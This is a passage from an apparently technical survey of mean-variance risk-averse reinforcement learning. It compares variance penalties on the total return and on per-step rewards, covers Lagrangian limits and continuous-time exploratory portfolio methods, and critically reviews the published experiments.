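*Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaces the second-moment critic with one that estimates the variance directly from squared temporal-difference errors. According to Panda and colleagues, the method has three learned parts, each with its own step size. The value critic learns fastest, the variance critic more slowly and the policy slowest, so that the faster parts are nearly settled when the slower ones update. Jain and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum. With importance sampling, their method can also learn from data collected by another policy.

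Panda and colleagues define the off-policy objective as the average of Q(s, a) − βσ²(s, a) over the first state and action, where σ²(s, a) is the variance of the return that follows. This objective leaves out variance due to differences between first states or actions. If half of runs start in a state where the return is always 90 and half in one where it is always 110, the return has a variance of 100 across runs, but the penalty is zero. A designer may want to ignore this variance if the agent can't control the starting state. With a single starting state, the objective leaves out only the variance from randomizing the first action.

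Later actions raise a larger problem. Panda and colleagues' own actor weights ∇log π by Q(s, a) − βσ²(s, a) at every step, using their proxy for the variance. Even with the exact variance, this weight ignores the reward already accumulated. Such an actor moves towards the equilibrium among later selves, where the agent always takes the second reward in the two-step example, rather than towards maximizing E[G] − β Var(G) at the start.

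Panda and colleagues (2026) compare their two methods with Jain and colleagues' method on the 12 × 12 grid, where rewards in a central zone are random. For each method, they tested seven values of β and chose the one that gave the lowest variance while reducing the mean return by at most 5%. Maps of where the trained agents went, based on 98 runs for each of ten training repetitions, show that the ordinary actor-critic often crossed the central zone. The agent with a learned variance critic mostly went around it along the bottom edge, on longer and more variable routes. The two agents without a variance critic avoided the zone almost completely.

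The comparison may understate what a variance critic can do. On the grid, Panda and colleagues gave the variance critic the same step size as the value critic, 0.1, although they describe the method as requiring a smaller one. In the continuous version of the task, the variance critic's step size was half the value critic's, and they describe their own methods as only competitive with the variance-critic method. The main approaches can't be ranked from this study because it doesn't include the methods of Tamar, Xie, or Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh.

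### Turning a limit into a changing penalty

A designer who wants Var(G) ≤ v can let the agent adjust β during training. In this role β is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on exceeding the limit. The problem becomes

min over β ≥ 0 of max over θ of E[G] − β(Var(G) − v).

The policy follows the usual gradient for the current β, and the agent occasionally updates the price:

β ← max(0, β + c(σ̂² − v)),

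where c is a small step size. The price rises while the variance is above the limit and falls while it is below. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh use this minimax form. Sangadi and colleagues keep β fixed.

The method may never settle if the best policy under the limit has to randomize. Suppose the limit is 50. The robot prefers the road when β is below 0.01, but the road's variance is 100, so β rises until the robot switches to the footbridge. The footbridge's variance is 0, so β then falls until the robot switches back. The road is as far above the limit as the footbridge is below it, so in the long run the robot spends about half of its training on each route. If training stops while the robot is using the road, the variance is twice the limit. If the robot instead picks one of its past policies at random before each delivery, the variance is 50.25, just above the limit. The quadratic penalty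 of Tamar and colleagues avoids the oscillation because its weight changes immediately with the excess variance.

Zhong, Wu and Wang (2023) make a stronger claim in the subtitle of *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*, that a variance-constrained actor-critic "provably finds globally optimal policy". Panda and colleagues describe the method as solving a minimax problem of the same kind, with a proof of convergence for overparameterized neural networks, which have many more parameters than they need to fit the data. Proofs of this type usually assume networks so wide that training them behaves almost like fitting a linear function, which removes many of the bad local optima that come from the network itself.

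Wide networks don't remove the difficulty that comes from the variance. For the robot with a limit of 50, the minimax problem has a value of 9.5, while the best policy within the limit has a mean of about 9.4975. The gap is small, but it means that even an exact solution to the minimax problem need not solve the original one. Unless P = NP, the NP-hardness results also rule out an algorithm that quickly finds the global optimum for every decision process. Penalizing a different variance doesn't obviously help, since Prashanth and Fu report that the problem is also NP-hard when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward and the variance measures how far single rewards are from that average. A guarantee of global optimality therefore needs assumptions that exclude the hard cases, and a designer would need to check that they hold for the process at hand before relying on the guarantee.

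## Should the penalty fall on each step's reward or on the total return?

The variance of the return is hard to optimize mainly because squaring a sum of rewards creates cross terms between every pair of steps. Some researchers therefore penalize the variation among the rewards at individual steps, which removes most of the difficulty. But this is a different quantity, so penalizing it can change which policy is best.

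### Picking one step at random

Suppose we pick one of an agent's runs at random, then pick one step from that run. We pick step t (counting from 0) with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so early steps are more likely. Let R be the reward at the chosen step. Its mean is E[R] = (1 − γ)E[G], and the per-step reward variance is Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²]. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) call this variance reward volatility in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, and maximize E[R] − β Var(R).

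When all runs have the same length and there is no discounting, every step can have the same probability. For the delivery robot, this gives:

| Route | Rewards in a run | Var(G) | Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | −1, 10 | 0 | 30.25 |
| Main road | 0, 0 or 0, 20 | 100 | 75 |

The footbridge always returns 9, but its two rewards differ, so its per-step variance is well above zero. The law of total variance shows exactly how the two quantities are related:

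Var(R) = (1 − γ)² Var(G) + E[variance of the rewards within a run].

With two equally likely steps, the factor (1 − γ)² becomes 1/4. Of the road's variance of 75, 25 then comes from differences between runs and 50 from differences within them. The footbridge's variance of 30.25 comes entirely from differences within the run.

The within-run term can't be negative, so

Var(G) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)².

Bisi and colleagues prove this bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An agent can therefore limit the variance of its return by making its per-step variance small enough. However, the bound is exact only if the rewards within each run are all the same. If rewards are independent with the same mean and a variance of 1, and γ = 0.99, the return has a variance of about 50, while the bound is 10,000.

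### Processes that never end

Before the idea was used in discounted problems, Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989) studied it in processes that run forever, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step. They measured risk by the average squared difference between each step's reward and that long-run average, a quantity now usually called the steady-state variance. According to *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (Ma, Ma and Xia, 2022), Filar, Kallenberg and Lee wrote the problem as a convex quadratic program and proved that some deterministic policy is optimal.

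The discounted version equals the steady-state variance of a process that returns to the start with probability 1 − γ after each step. Ma and colleagues also show that the discounted criterion approaches the long-run one as γ approaches 1. If the starting state already follows the policy's long-run distribution, the discount factor makes no difference.

Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, found a way to improve policies step by step under this criterion. Let μ be the average reward of the current policy and μ′ that of a new one. Holding μ fixed turns r − β(r − μ)² into an ordinary reward. Switching to the new policy then changes the true objective by

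(change in the average of r − β(r − μ)²) + β(μ′ − μ)².

The last term is never negative, so a policy that does better on the ordinary problem also does better on the original one. Xia's algorithm computes μ, improves the policy for the reward with μ held fixed, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

The algorithm can stop too early because it leaves out the same term. Suppose a machine has two settings, one that yields 0 at every step and one that yields 10, and let β = 0.2. Neither setting has any variance, so the second is better. But if the machine starts on the first, μ is 0 and the fixed-μ reward for the second is 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so the algorithm keeps the first setting. Adding the missing term, β(μ′ − μ)² = 20, would turn this apparent loss of 10 into the true gain of 10.

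If every policy has the same average reward, this term is always zero and the algorithm finds the global optimum. Xia's main example, a wind farm with a battery, meets this condition if the farm may not discard any wind power. The farm produces between 0 and 5 megawatts, and a controller smooths the output each hour by charging or discharging the 5-megawatt-hour battery. The battery in the model loses no energy, so every policy delivers the same average power when none is discarded.

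The wind farm also shows why someone might want a per-step penalty for its own sake. A grid operator cares about the power in each hour, but a penalty on the variance of the year's total energy would give the controller almost no reason to smooth the hourly power, because the battery can change that total by at most 5 megawatt-hours.

In *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Xia and Ma (2023) deal with the local optima by treating the fixed mean as an auxiliary target y that can take any value. For each y, the agent faces an ordinary decision process, and the best policy stays the same over intervals of y. Their algorithm uses the policies it has found to rule out others that can't be optimal, and reaches the global optimum after finitely many rounds. Xia and Ma describe it as the first algorithm to do this efficiently. The number of intervals may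 be very large, so their result need not conflict with the NP-hardness that Prashanth and Fu report for this criterion.

An approximate answer is much easier to get. Trying values of y that are h apart gives a policy within βh²/4 of the optimum, just as it does for the total return. If rewards lie between −1 and 20, β = 0.1 and h = 0.5, solving 43 ordinary problems gives a policy within about 0.006 of the optimum. With the per-step penalty, each problem needs only the original state, whereas with the total return the state must also include the accumulated reward.

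### Why ordinary methods work again

In the discounted setting, write m for E[R] under the current policy. The expected discounted sum of squared deviations after taking action a in state s satisfies

X(s, a) = (r − m)² + γE[X(s′, a′)].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with (r − m)² as the reward. It is linear and uses the same discount factor as the equation for the expected return Q(s, a), so the two equations combine into one for Q − βX, with reward r − β(r − m)². The recursion for the variance of the return can't be combined with the equation for Q in this way because it discounts by γ² and contains the square of the value function.

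The reward r − β(r − m)² still depends on the policy through m. However, E[(R − y)²] is smallest at y = m, so a small change in m has no first-order effect, and the policy gradient is the usual one with Q − βX in place of Q. Bisi and colleagues need three separate batches of runs to estimate X without bias, but in practice they use one. This adds a bias equal to the variance of the estimated mean, which disappears as the batch grows.

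They also adapt trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The new policy's objective is at least the old policy's objective plus the average advantage of the new policy's actions, where an action's advantage is its value minus the old policy's average value in that state. The inequality comes from dropping a squared term like Xia's. The agent has data only from states that the old policy visited, so the method subtracts a penalty for the difference between the policies. Maximizing this lower bound guarantees that no update reduces the mean-volatility objective. The guarantee is attractive for an agent that learns while trading real money, but practical versions use approximations that lose it.

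Bisi and colleagues test both their trust region volatility optimization (TRVO) and a plain policy-gradient version on two financial tasks, one of which is a variant of Tamar and colleagues' portfolio problem. On that problem, the plain version, which penalizes per-step variance, produced almost the same trade-off between mean and total-return variance as Tamar and colleagues' method, which penalizes total-return variance directly. It also did better on per-step variance.

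In the other task, an agent bought, sold or stayed out of the S&P 500 index over 50-day periods, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019 and paying a fee whenever it changed position. TRVO gave a better trade-off between return and per-step variance than TRPO with an exponential utility applied to each reward. It also beat the plain policy gradient, which had not converged after the same number of updates. The trading test didn't include a method that penalizes total-return variance. Bisi and colleagues left testing on new market data to future work.

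### Mean-variance policy iteration

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, make the method simpler still by fixing the target while the policy changes. The agent alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to E[R] under the current policy.
2. Run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the reward r − βr² + 2βry.

The new reward is r − β(r − y)² without the constant −βy². Zhang and colleagues prove that the objective never falls between rounds if the agent carries out both steps exactly. Xia and Yu later used the same alternation for the total return, but included the accumulated reward in the state. The per-step version has the same weakness as Xia's algorithm and can stay on the machine setting that yields 0.

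Its main advantage is that step 2 can use any existing method, including methods that learn from stored experience. When y changes, the agent can recalculate the modified reward for every stored step. It can also learn entirely from data that other policies collected. In a four-state test with only such data, the agent chose the risky action less often as β increased.

The main experiments use TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies from stored experience, on eight simulated robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues added noise to every action because the tasks otherwise have random starting states but predictable movements. After a million training steps with β = 1, they measured the returns of 100 further runs and repeated the whole procedure ten times. In six of the tasks, the variance of the total return fell substantially compared with ordinary TD3:

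| Task | Change in mean return | Change in Var(G) | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +30% |

The other two tasks showed almost no change. The first three rows are the strongest results because the agent greatly reduced variance while giving up little or no return. The agent was trained on per-step variance, but the table reports the variance of the total return, so these results also show that training on a loose bound can work well.

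Zhang and colleagues' main comparison is less informative. They score each agent by E[G] − Var(G) and find that their method beats TD3 in six of the eight tasks and beats their own version of TRVO, built on a different trust-region-style algorithm, in seven. The returns are so large that variance makes up nearly all of the score. On HalfCheetah, their method improved the score by 99%, but an agent that earned 0 in every run would have improved it by 100%. TRVO improved the HalfCheetah score by 92%, even though its mean return fell by 87% and its Sharpe ratio by 54%.

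The methods of Tamar and colleagues, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, and Xie and colleagues, which all penalize total-return variance, learned almost nothing in these tasks, except for Xie and colleagues' method on a reaching task. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their claim that per-step variance is easier to optimize. The claim is probably true, but the comparison also changes the underlying learning algorithm. The older methods were not designed for neural networks and can't reuse stored experience.

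Most of the tasks also suit a per-step penalty. A robot rewarded for its speed gets similar rewards throughout a steady run, so the variance within a run is small and Var(R) mostly reflects differences between runs.

### When a certain return looks risky

Tasks that pay at the end are very different. *An Alternative to Variance* objects that if the policy, the environment and the rewards are all deterministic, Var(G) is zero but Var(R) usually isn't. Consider a run of ten equally weighted steps with nothing random in it:

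| Rewards in the run | Total | Var(G) | Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of −1, then 10 | 1 | 0 | 10.89 |
| Nine of −1, then 20 | 11 | 0 | 39.69 |
| Nine of 0, then 11 | 11 | 0 | 10.89 |
| Ten of 1.1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 increases the run's return without making it less certain, but it nearly quadruples the per-step variance. At β = 0.1, the objective E[R] − β Var(R) falls from −0.99 to −2.87. An agent that never reaches the goal and earns −1 at all ten steps has zero variance and scores −1, so it would be optimal to miss the goal worth 20 every time.

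In mean-variance policy iteration, the problem appears directly in the modified reward. With β = 0.1 and y = 1.1, the goal reward of 20 becomes

20 − 0.1 × 400 + 2 × 0.1 × 20 × 1.1 = −15.6,

while an ordinary step of −1 becomes −1.32. It's even worse early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the goal and y is close to −1. The goal is then worth −24. *An Alternative to Variance* reports that this change to the reward kept its agent from reaching the goal of a maze.

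The last three rows of the table have the same total, so without discounting they score the same on any objective that uses only the mean and variance of the return. They differ only in when the reward arrives. Designers often move reward from the end of a task to earlier steps to make learning easier, and under a per-step penalty this can change which policy is best.

A plan can also reduce risk in a way that lowers the variance of the total return but not the per-step variance. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's two-step gambling example, taking the second reward only after bad luck gives a return of 1 every time, while taking it only after good luck gives 0 or 2. Under both plans, half of all rewards are 0 and half are 1, so E[R] is 0.5 and Var(R) is 0.25. Var(R) depends on how often each reward occurs, not on which rewards occur together. An agent penalized for Var(R) therefore doesn't need to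 remember its accumulated reward, but it also has no reason to offset one outcome with another.

### Matching the variance to the purpose

Penalizing per-step variance is better when each step has consequences of its own. Bisi and colleagues give the example of a bank that has to monitor its trading positions every day. A position that ends the year where it began has a low-variance total even if it swung widely in between. They illustrate this with a deterministic process that has two routes. One alternates between a loss of 1 and an offsetting gain, and the other does the same with a loss of 10 but earns slightly more on average. A penalty on total-return variance always favors the route with the large swings, however small its advantage, because both totals have zero variance. Ma and colleagues argue similarly that a self-driving car has to be safe at every point along the road.

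Per-step variance doesn't capture every concern about interim losses, however. Investors often care about drawdown, the fall in wealth from an earlier peak, which depends on the order of rewards. Rewards that alternate between −1 and 1 never take wealth more than 1 below its peak. Five losses of 1 followed by five gains of 1 take it 5 below, yet both sequences have a per-step variance of 1. To avoid drawdowns, an agent must keep track of its past gains and losses. Per-step variance is better suited to machine wear if the damage from each step's load doesn't depend on other steps and the reward reflects that load. If sudden changes between steps cause the damage, order matters here too.

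A designer who already knows the target level may not need a variance penalty. If a wind farm should deliver 3 megawatts, subtracting the squared difference between its output and 3 megawatts at each step gives an ordinary reward function. Per-step variance is useful when the agent also has to find the target level.

When only the final result matters, as with a pension paid out on one date or a parcel due by a deadline, the penalty should be on Var(G). Per-step variance can still serve as a substitute if rewards arrive steadily and are similar in size, as in most of the robot tasks. The designer should then measure Var(G) on fresh runs of the trained policy, since Var(R) may have fallen only because rewards became smoother within each run, with the totals as variable as before.

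## How does mean-variance learning work in continuous time?

An investor who needs money on a fixed date has reason to penalize the variance of final wealth, and can trade at almost any moment before that date. Mathematicians often model this problem in continuous time, as the limit of trading more and more often. The model gives exact formulas for the best policy, so a learning agent has to estimate only a few unknown numbers.

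### Wealth as a random path

The simplest market has one stock and a safe asset that pays interest at rate r. Over a short time dt, the stock's return is

μ dt + σ dW.

The drift μ is the average return per year, and the volatility σ sets the size of the fluctuations. The shock dW is drawn independently at every instant from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt. The shocks add up to a random path called Brownian motion.

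Over a short interval, the shocks are much larger than the drift μ, so the drift is hard to estimate. After n years of prices, the estimate of μ has a standard error of σ/√n, however often the investor looks at the price. If the volatility σ is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points after 25 years. The volatility is much easier to estimate from frequent prices.

If the investor holds u dollars of the stock, wealth X (discounted at the interest rate) changes by

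dX = σu(ρ dt + dW), where ρ = (μ − r)/σ.

The number ρ is the stock's Sharpe ratio. The investor adjusts u continuously to minimize the variance of final wealth, Var(X_T), subject to a target mean z. A Lagrange multiplier turns this into minimizing E[(X_T − w)²] for a fixed number w, which the investor then sets so that the mean comes out at z. With a known market and initial wealth x₀, the solution is

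u = (ρ/σ)(w − X), with w = (z e^(ρ²T) − x₀)/(e^(ρ²T) − 1).

This is a precommitted plan, like Li and Ng's discrete-time one. For example, with a drift of 30%, a volatility of 20%, an interest rate of 2%, an initial wealth of 1 and a target of 1.4 after one year, ρ = 1.4 and w ≈ 1.47. The investor starts with about 3.26 in stock, most of it bought with borrowed money. The variance of final wealth is only 0.026.

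Under this plan, wealth never reaches w because the holding shrinks to zero as the gap closes. The investor therefore never has to short a good stock, which can happen with discrete trading. But the holding grows without limit as wealth falls. In the example, wealth has about a 3% chance of dropping below zero at some point in the year, and the model assumes the investor can keep trading when it does.

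### A distribution over holdings

An investor who doesn't know μ and σ can't use the formula directly. Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, proposed an "exploratory" version of the problem for a learning agent. At each moment the agent chooses a probability density π(u) and draws its holding from that density. If the density has mean m and variance s², wealth has drift ρσm and volatility σ√(m² + s²), so randomizing adds volatility without adding drift.

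To make the agent explore anyway, Wang and Zhou reward the entropy of the density, −∫π ln π du, which is larger when the density is more spread out. The agent minimizes

E[(X_T − w)²] − τ × (entropy accumulated up to time T),

where the entropy weight τ sets how much exploration is worth. As before, w enforces the target mean.

The best density follows from dynamic programming, which works here because w is fixed. Let v(t, x) be the lowest achievable value of the objective from time t with wealth x, and write v′ and v″ for its first and second derivatives in x. Holding u dollars of stock changes the expected v at the rate

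c(u) = ρσu v′ + ½σ²u² v″.

The second term arises because shocks move wealth up and down, which changes the average of a curved function of wealth. The agent chooses π to minimize the average of c(u) + τ ln π(u), so the optimal π(u) is proportional to exp(−c(u)/τ). This density is normal (Gaussian) because c(u) is quadratic in u.

At the deadline v is quadratic in wealth, and it stays quadratic when calculated backwards:

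v(t, x) = (x − w)² e^(−ρ²(T − t)) + a function of time.

Substituting this gives the optimal policy, a normal distribution with

mean (ρ/σ)(w − x) and variance (τ/2σ²) e^(ρ²(T − t)).

The mean holding is the one from the known-market formula and doesn't depend on τ. The variance of the holding doesn't depend on wealth. Exploration doesn't change the mean of final wealth or the value of w, but it adds τT/2 to the variance of final wealth.

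Exploration fades as the deadline approaches, with the variance of the density shrinking from (τ/2σ²)e^(ρ²T) to τ/2σ². A plausible explanation is that early mistakes do less harm. On average, later trading reduces a squared gap between wealth and w by the factor e^(−ρ²(T − t)), so a random loss early in the year mostly disappears by the end, while a loss on the last day stays. Wang and Zhou instead say that the agent has learned more by the end and should exploit what it knows, but that can't explain the formula, whose derivation assumes that ρ and σ are known from the start.

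### From policy improvement to an algorithm

Wang and Zhou prove a policy-improvement theorem. Take any policy whose value function V is smooth and curves upwards in wealth, and replace it with the normal distribution with

mean −(ρ/σ)V′/V″ and variance τ/(σ²V″).

If the new policy is admissible, its value is at least as good as the old policy's at every time and wealth level. This is because the new policy is the best choice at each moment for an agent that will follow the old policy afterwards, and using it at every moment can only add to the gain.

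Starting from a normal policy with mean a(x − w) and variance c₁e^(c₂(T − t)), two improvements reach the optimum. The first corrects the mean and the second corrects the variance. This fast convergence requires the exact value function and the true ρ and σ, however. The practical algorithm learns approximations instead:

1. Run the current policy for one episode, such as a year of daily trading. Draw a holding each day and record the resulting wealth.
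2. Compare each change in the estimated value function with the entropy reward for that step. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared discrepancies.
3. Put the new parameters into the improvement formula to get the next policy.
4. Every few episodes, lower w if average final wealth was above z and raise it if it was below.

The value function has the quadratic form above with unknown coefficients, and the policy has two parameters, so the agent doesn't need a neural network.

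Wang and Zhou's claim that the algorithm avoids estimating the market's parameters is true only in a limited sense, because their formulas convert the two policy parameters into σ and the size of ρ. The agent also has to be told the sign of ρ, which determines whether to buy the stock or bet against it.

Step 2 has a more serious problem, which Jia and Zhou raised in 2022 and Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024) repeat in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Even the true value function moves randomly with the stock price. Over one trading day, the random part of this movement scales with √(1/252), about 0.063, and the predictable part with 1/252, about 0.004, so the squared discrepancy is mostly noise. An agent can reduce the discrepancy by choosing a value function that responds less to the price, even if that function is less accurate.

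### The simulations

Wang and Zhou tested the algorithm on simulated stocks, using seven drifts from −50% to 50% and four volatilities from 10% to 40%. The agent traded daily for a year with a target of 1.4 and trained for 20,000 episodes with τ = 2.

Wang and Zhou compared their algorithm with adaptive control and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Adaptive control re-estimates μ and σ each day from the last 100 prices and puts the estimates into the known-market formula. DDPG trains one neural network to choose holdings and another to evaluate them. Wang and Zhou's algorithm had a higher Sharpe ratio than adaptive control in all 28 markets and than DDPG in 23. It trained in under 10 seconds on a laptop, while DDPG took about three hours. DDPG was also erratic, with average final wealth below zero in two markets.

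The table gives the Sharpe ratio of final wealth in five of the markets. The last column gives the highest ratio possible with continuous trading in a known market, √(e^(ρ²T) − 1).

| Drift, volatility | Wang and Zhou | Adaptive control | DDPG | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 30%, 40% | 0.72 | 0.02 | −0.66 | 0.80 |
| 30%, 20% | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.61 | 2.47 |
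| 50%, 20% | 2.35 | 0.21 | 6.50 | 17.8 |
| 30%, 10% | 2.79 | 0.74 | −2.41 | 50.4 |

The algorithm comes close to the maximum when the stock is only moderately attractive but falls far short when the stock is very attractive. Wang and Zhou say that tuning the algorithm's settings for each market would bring it close to the maximum.

The comparison with adaptive control is unfair because adaptive control had much less data. It estimated the drift from 100 daily prices, which gives a standard error of about 32 percentage points when volatility is 20%. The learning agent trained on 20,000 simulated years, enough to estimate the drift to within about 0.14 points by simple averaging. A short window makes sense if the market keeps changing, and Wang and Zhou also tested a changing market, where their algorithm's results were the most stable. But the stock's Sharpe ratio changed by only 0.0001 a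 year in that test.

The results also don't match the theory of exploration. With τ = 2 and T = 1, the optimal exploratory policy adds 1 to the variance of final wealth. In the market with a drift of 30% and a volatility of 20%, this would give a total variance of about 1.03 and a Sharpe ratio of about 0.39. The reported variance for that market is 0.062, and the variance is below 1 in 27 of the 28 markets. The trained policies therefore seem to have explored much less than the formula prescribes, which helped their scores. The simulations show that a policy with the right shape can work well, but not that the algorithm finds the optimum of its objective.

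### Does a small investor need to explore?

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that a small investor learns nothing about the market from random trades. If the investor's orders don't move prices, the price record alone shows what any other holding would have earned. A gambler has to play a slot machine to learn about its payouts, but an investor can calculate the result of a trade without making it.

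Random holdings are still useful for training, because the policy-gradient formula that Huang and colleagues use works only for random policies. Their agent samples random holdings to learn from, but it trades the mean of the distribution. They prove that trading the mean is better for the investor, since a less random policy with the same mean holding gives the same expected wealth with no more variance.

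Their algorithm also replaces the faulty squared-error step. If the value function is correct, the sum of its value and the accumulated entropy term is a martingale, meaning it has no predictable trend. The agent adjusts the value function until changes in this sum are uncorrelated with information it already had, as in temporal-difference learning. It then updates the policy by gradient steps. The policy's mean holding is φ₁(w − x), where φ₁ has one entry per stock. The agent learns φ₁ directly, without converting it into a drift or volatility.

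Huang and colleagues find that gradient estimates are noisy if the holdings are almost deterministic or vary a lot during training, so an intermediate amount of randomness is best.

For stocks with constant drifts and volatilities, Huang and colleagues prove that φ₁ converges to its optimal value with probability 1. They also bound the regret, the total shortfall in the Sharpe ratio compared with an investor who knows the market. After N episodes the expected regret is at most

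C + C√(N (log N)^p log log N),

where C and p are constants. The average shortfall per episode therefore goes to zero at a rate of roughly 1/√N, so it takes about 100 times as many episodes to make the bound ten times smaller. They describe this as the first such result for a continuous-time mean-variance agent that doesn't estimate a model.

The theorem has little bearing on any realistic amount of training. To control the noise, the algorithm caps the size of φ₁, and the cap in the theorem eventually grows like (log log n)^(1/8). After a million episodes this is about 1.13. A stock with an excess return of 8% and a volatility of 20% requires φ₁ = 2, which the cap reaches only when log log n = 256. The schedule only has to hold eventually, so a practical version can start with a looser cap, but the constants in the bound could then be enormous.

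### Twenty years of stock prices

The empirical study is better evidence about practice. Huang and colleagues ran 100 experiments, each with ten stocks chosen at random from a set of 300 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They trained or estimated all the strategies on data from 1990–2000 and tested them on 2000–2020, with a target return of 15% a year. The 13 benchmarks included the index itself, equal weights, several estimation methods and two general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms.

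| Strategy | Return per year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Recovery time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 12.2% | 23.2% | 0.53 | 62% | 521 |
| Equal weights | 10.3% | 21.8% | 0.48 | 59% | 544 |
| Minimum variance | 8.9% | 18.3% | 0.50 | 50% | 989 |
| One-period mean-variance, estimated | 4.2% | 14.8% | 0.30 | 44% | 1,349 |
| Continuous-time formula, estimated | −6.8% | 122.3% | 0.08 | 83% | 1,811 |
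| DDPG | 4.2% | 21.8% | 0.22 | 55% | 1,213 |
| S&P 500 index | 4.1% | 18.9% | 0.22 | 57% | 1,021 |

Using the continuous-time formula with estimated parameters led to such large positions that 39% of the experiments ended in bankruptcy, while the learned policy never led to bankruptcy. Small errors in the estimated drifts can produce huge holdings, and learning the policy directly avoided this.

The advantage over equal weights is much smaller. The learned policy ended with more money in 70 of the 100 experiments, and after trading costs of 0.5% it still had a higher Sharpe ratio, 0.51 against 0.47. Its portfolios were quite similar to equal weighting, with total positions averaging 102% of wealth and no single stock above 19%. It did best relative to other methods in 2000–2010, when the index fell. In the rising market of 2010–2020, several methods had higher Sharpe ratios, which Huang and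 colleagues attribute to those methods' heavier borrowing and more concentrated positions.

The stocks had to be listed continuously from 1990 to 2020, so the sample leaves out every company that failed or was taken over. An equally weighted portfolio of the survivors earned 10.3% a year, against 4.1% for the index, which also appears to leave out dividends that the stock returns include. These differences make the comparison with the index misleading, but they matter less when comparing strategies that hold the same stocks. The 100 experiments also share one market history, so their small standard errors reflect the choice of stocks and don't measure how the ranking would change in another 20 years.

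The study doesn't really test continuous trading either. Every strategy used a one-month planning horizon and rebalanced monthly, so each plan contained a single trading decision. The agent therefore limited the variance of each month's result, which is closer to a per-step penalty than to a penalty on the variance of wealth after 20 years.

### Several stocks

Li, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *The Exploratory Multi-Asset Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection using Reinforcement Learning*, extend Wang and Zhou's approach to several stocks whose drifts and volatilities may change over time. The optimal policy is a normal distribution over whole portfolios. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the stocks' returns, the covariance of the holdings is

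(τ/2β) e^(K(T − t)) Σ⁻¹,

where K is the average squared Sharpe ratio of the best stock combination over the remaining time. The agent therefore explores most in combinations of stocks that carry little risk.

Learning everything at once proved unstable, so Li and colleagues split the task. Their agent learns each stock's excess return separately, estimates the inverse covariance matrix with a standard statistical method, and then learns K. Relying on these return and covariance estimates makes the method much less model-free.

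In a simulation with two stocks, the errors in the estimated excess returns fell to about 1% and 3%. But the agent trained on 2,500 months of prices, and an unbiased estimate from that much data would typically be off by about 12% for the first stock and 13% for the second. Resampling the same prices can't add information, so the small errors are probably partly due to luck.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on real prices from 2012 to 2024, with daily trading. The table compares its Sharpe ratio with that of an equally weighted portfolio:

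| Stocks | Learned policy | Equal weights | Learned policy, after costs | Equal weights, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 from the Dow Jones index | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 57 from the NASDAQ 100 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 340 from the S&P 500 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.99 |

The learned policy replaced about 10% of the portfolio every day, compared with less than 1% for equal weights. After costs, its advantage disappeared for the Dow stocks and remained substantial only for the largest group. The samples also favor survivors because they consist of index members that were already listed before 2000.

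### Jumps and equilibrium policies

Real prices sometimes jump, for instance after unexpected news. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization with Jumps* (Bender and Nguyen, 2023) allows jumps of any kind with finite variance. Wang and Zhou could describe the effect of random holdings through the mean and variance of wealth changes, but these don't determine how wealth jumps. Bender and Nguyen therefore start with an agent that draws its holdings at separate times, then let the gaps between draws shrink to zero.

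They prove that the optimal policy is still normally distributed, but they run no experiments. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Gao and colleagues that the same learning algorithm works whether or not the market has jumps, so the investor doesn't need to know beforehand.

The policy stays normal because the expected squared distance from w is still quadratic in the holding. For the same reason, with one stock and constant parameters, only the mean and variance of the stock's returns affect the policy. A stock that moves smoothly gets the same policy as one that is usually calm but occasionally crashes if their returns have the same mean and variance.

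Dai, Dong and Jia (2023), in *Learning Equilibrium Mean-Variance Strategy*, have the agent learn an equilibrium policy instead of a precommitted one. With one stock, constant parameters and the objective E[X_T] − β Var(X_T) plus the entropy reward, the equilibrium policy works out as a normal distribution with

mean (μ − r)/(2βσ²) and variance τ/(2βσ²).

Neither depends on wealth or time, so exploration no longer decreases over time. An equilibrium investor doesn't bet more after losses to make up for them, so a random loss does as much harm at the start as at the end.

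### What depends on linear dynamics and a quadratic objective

Wang and Zhou call their method "almost model-free" because it needs only two features of the problem: changes in wealth must be linear in wealth and holdings, and the objective must be quadratic in final wealth. Most of the continuous-time results depend on these features, including the normally distributed policy, the independence of its mean from τ, the convergence in two policy improvements and the simple formula for the value function. Linearity also lets Xia and Yu's algorithm find the global optimum in discrete time.

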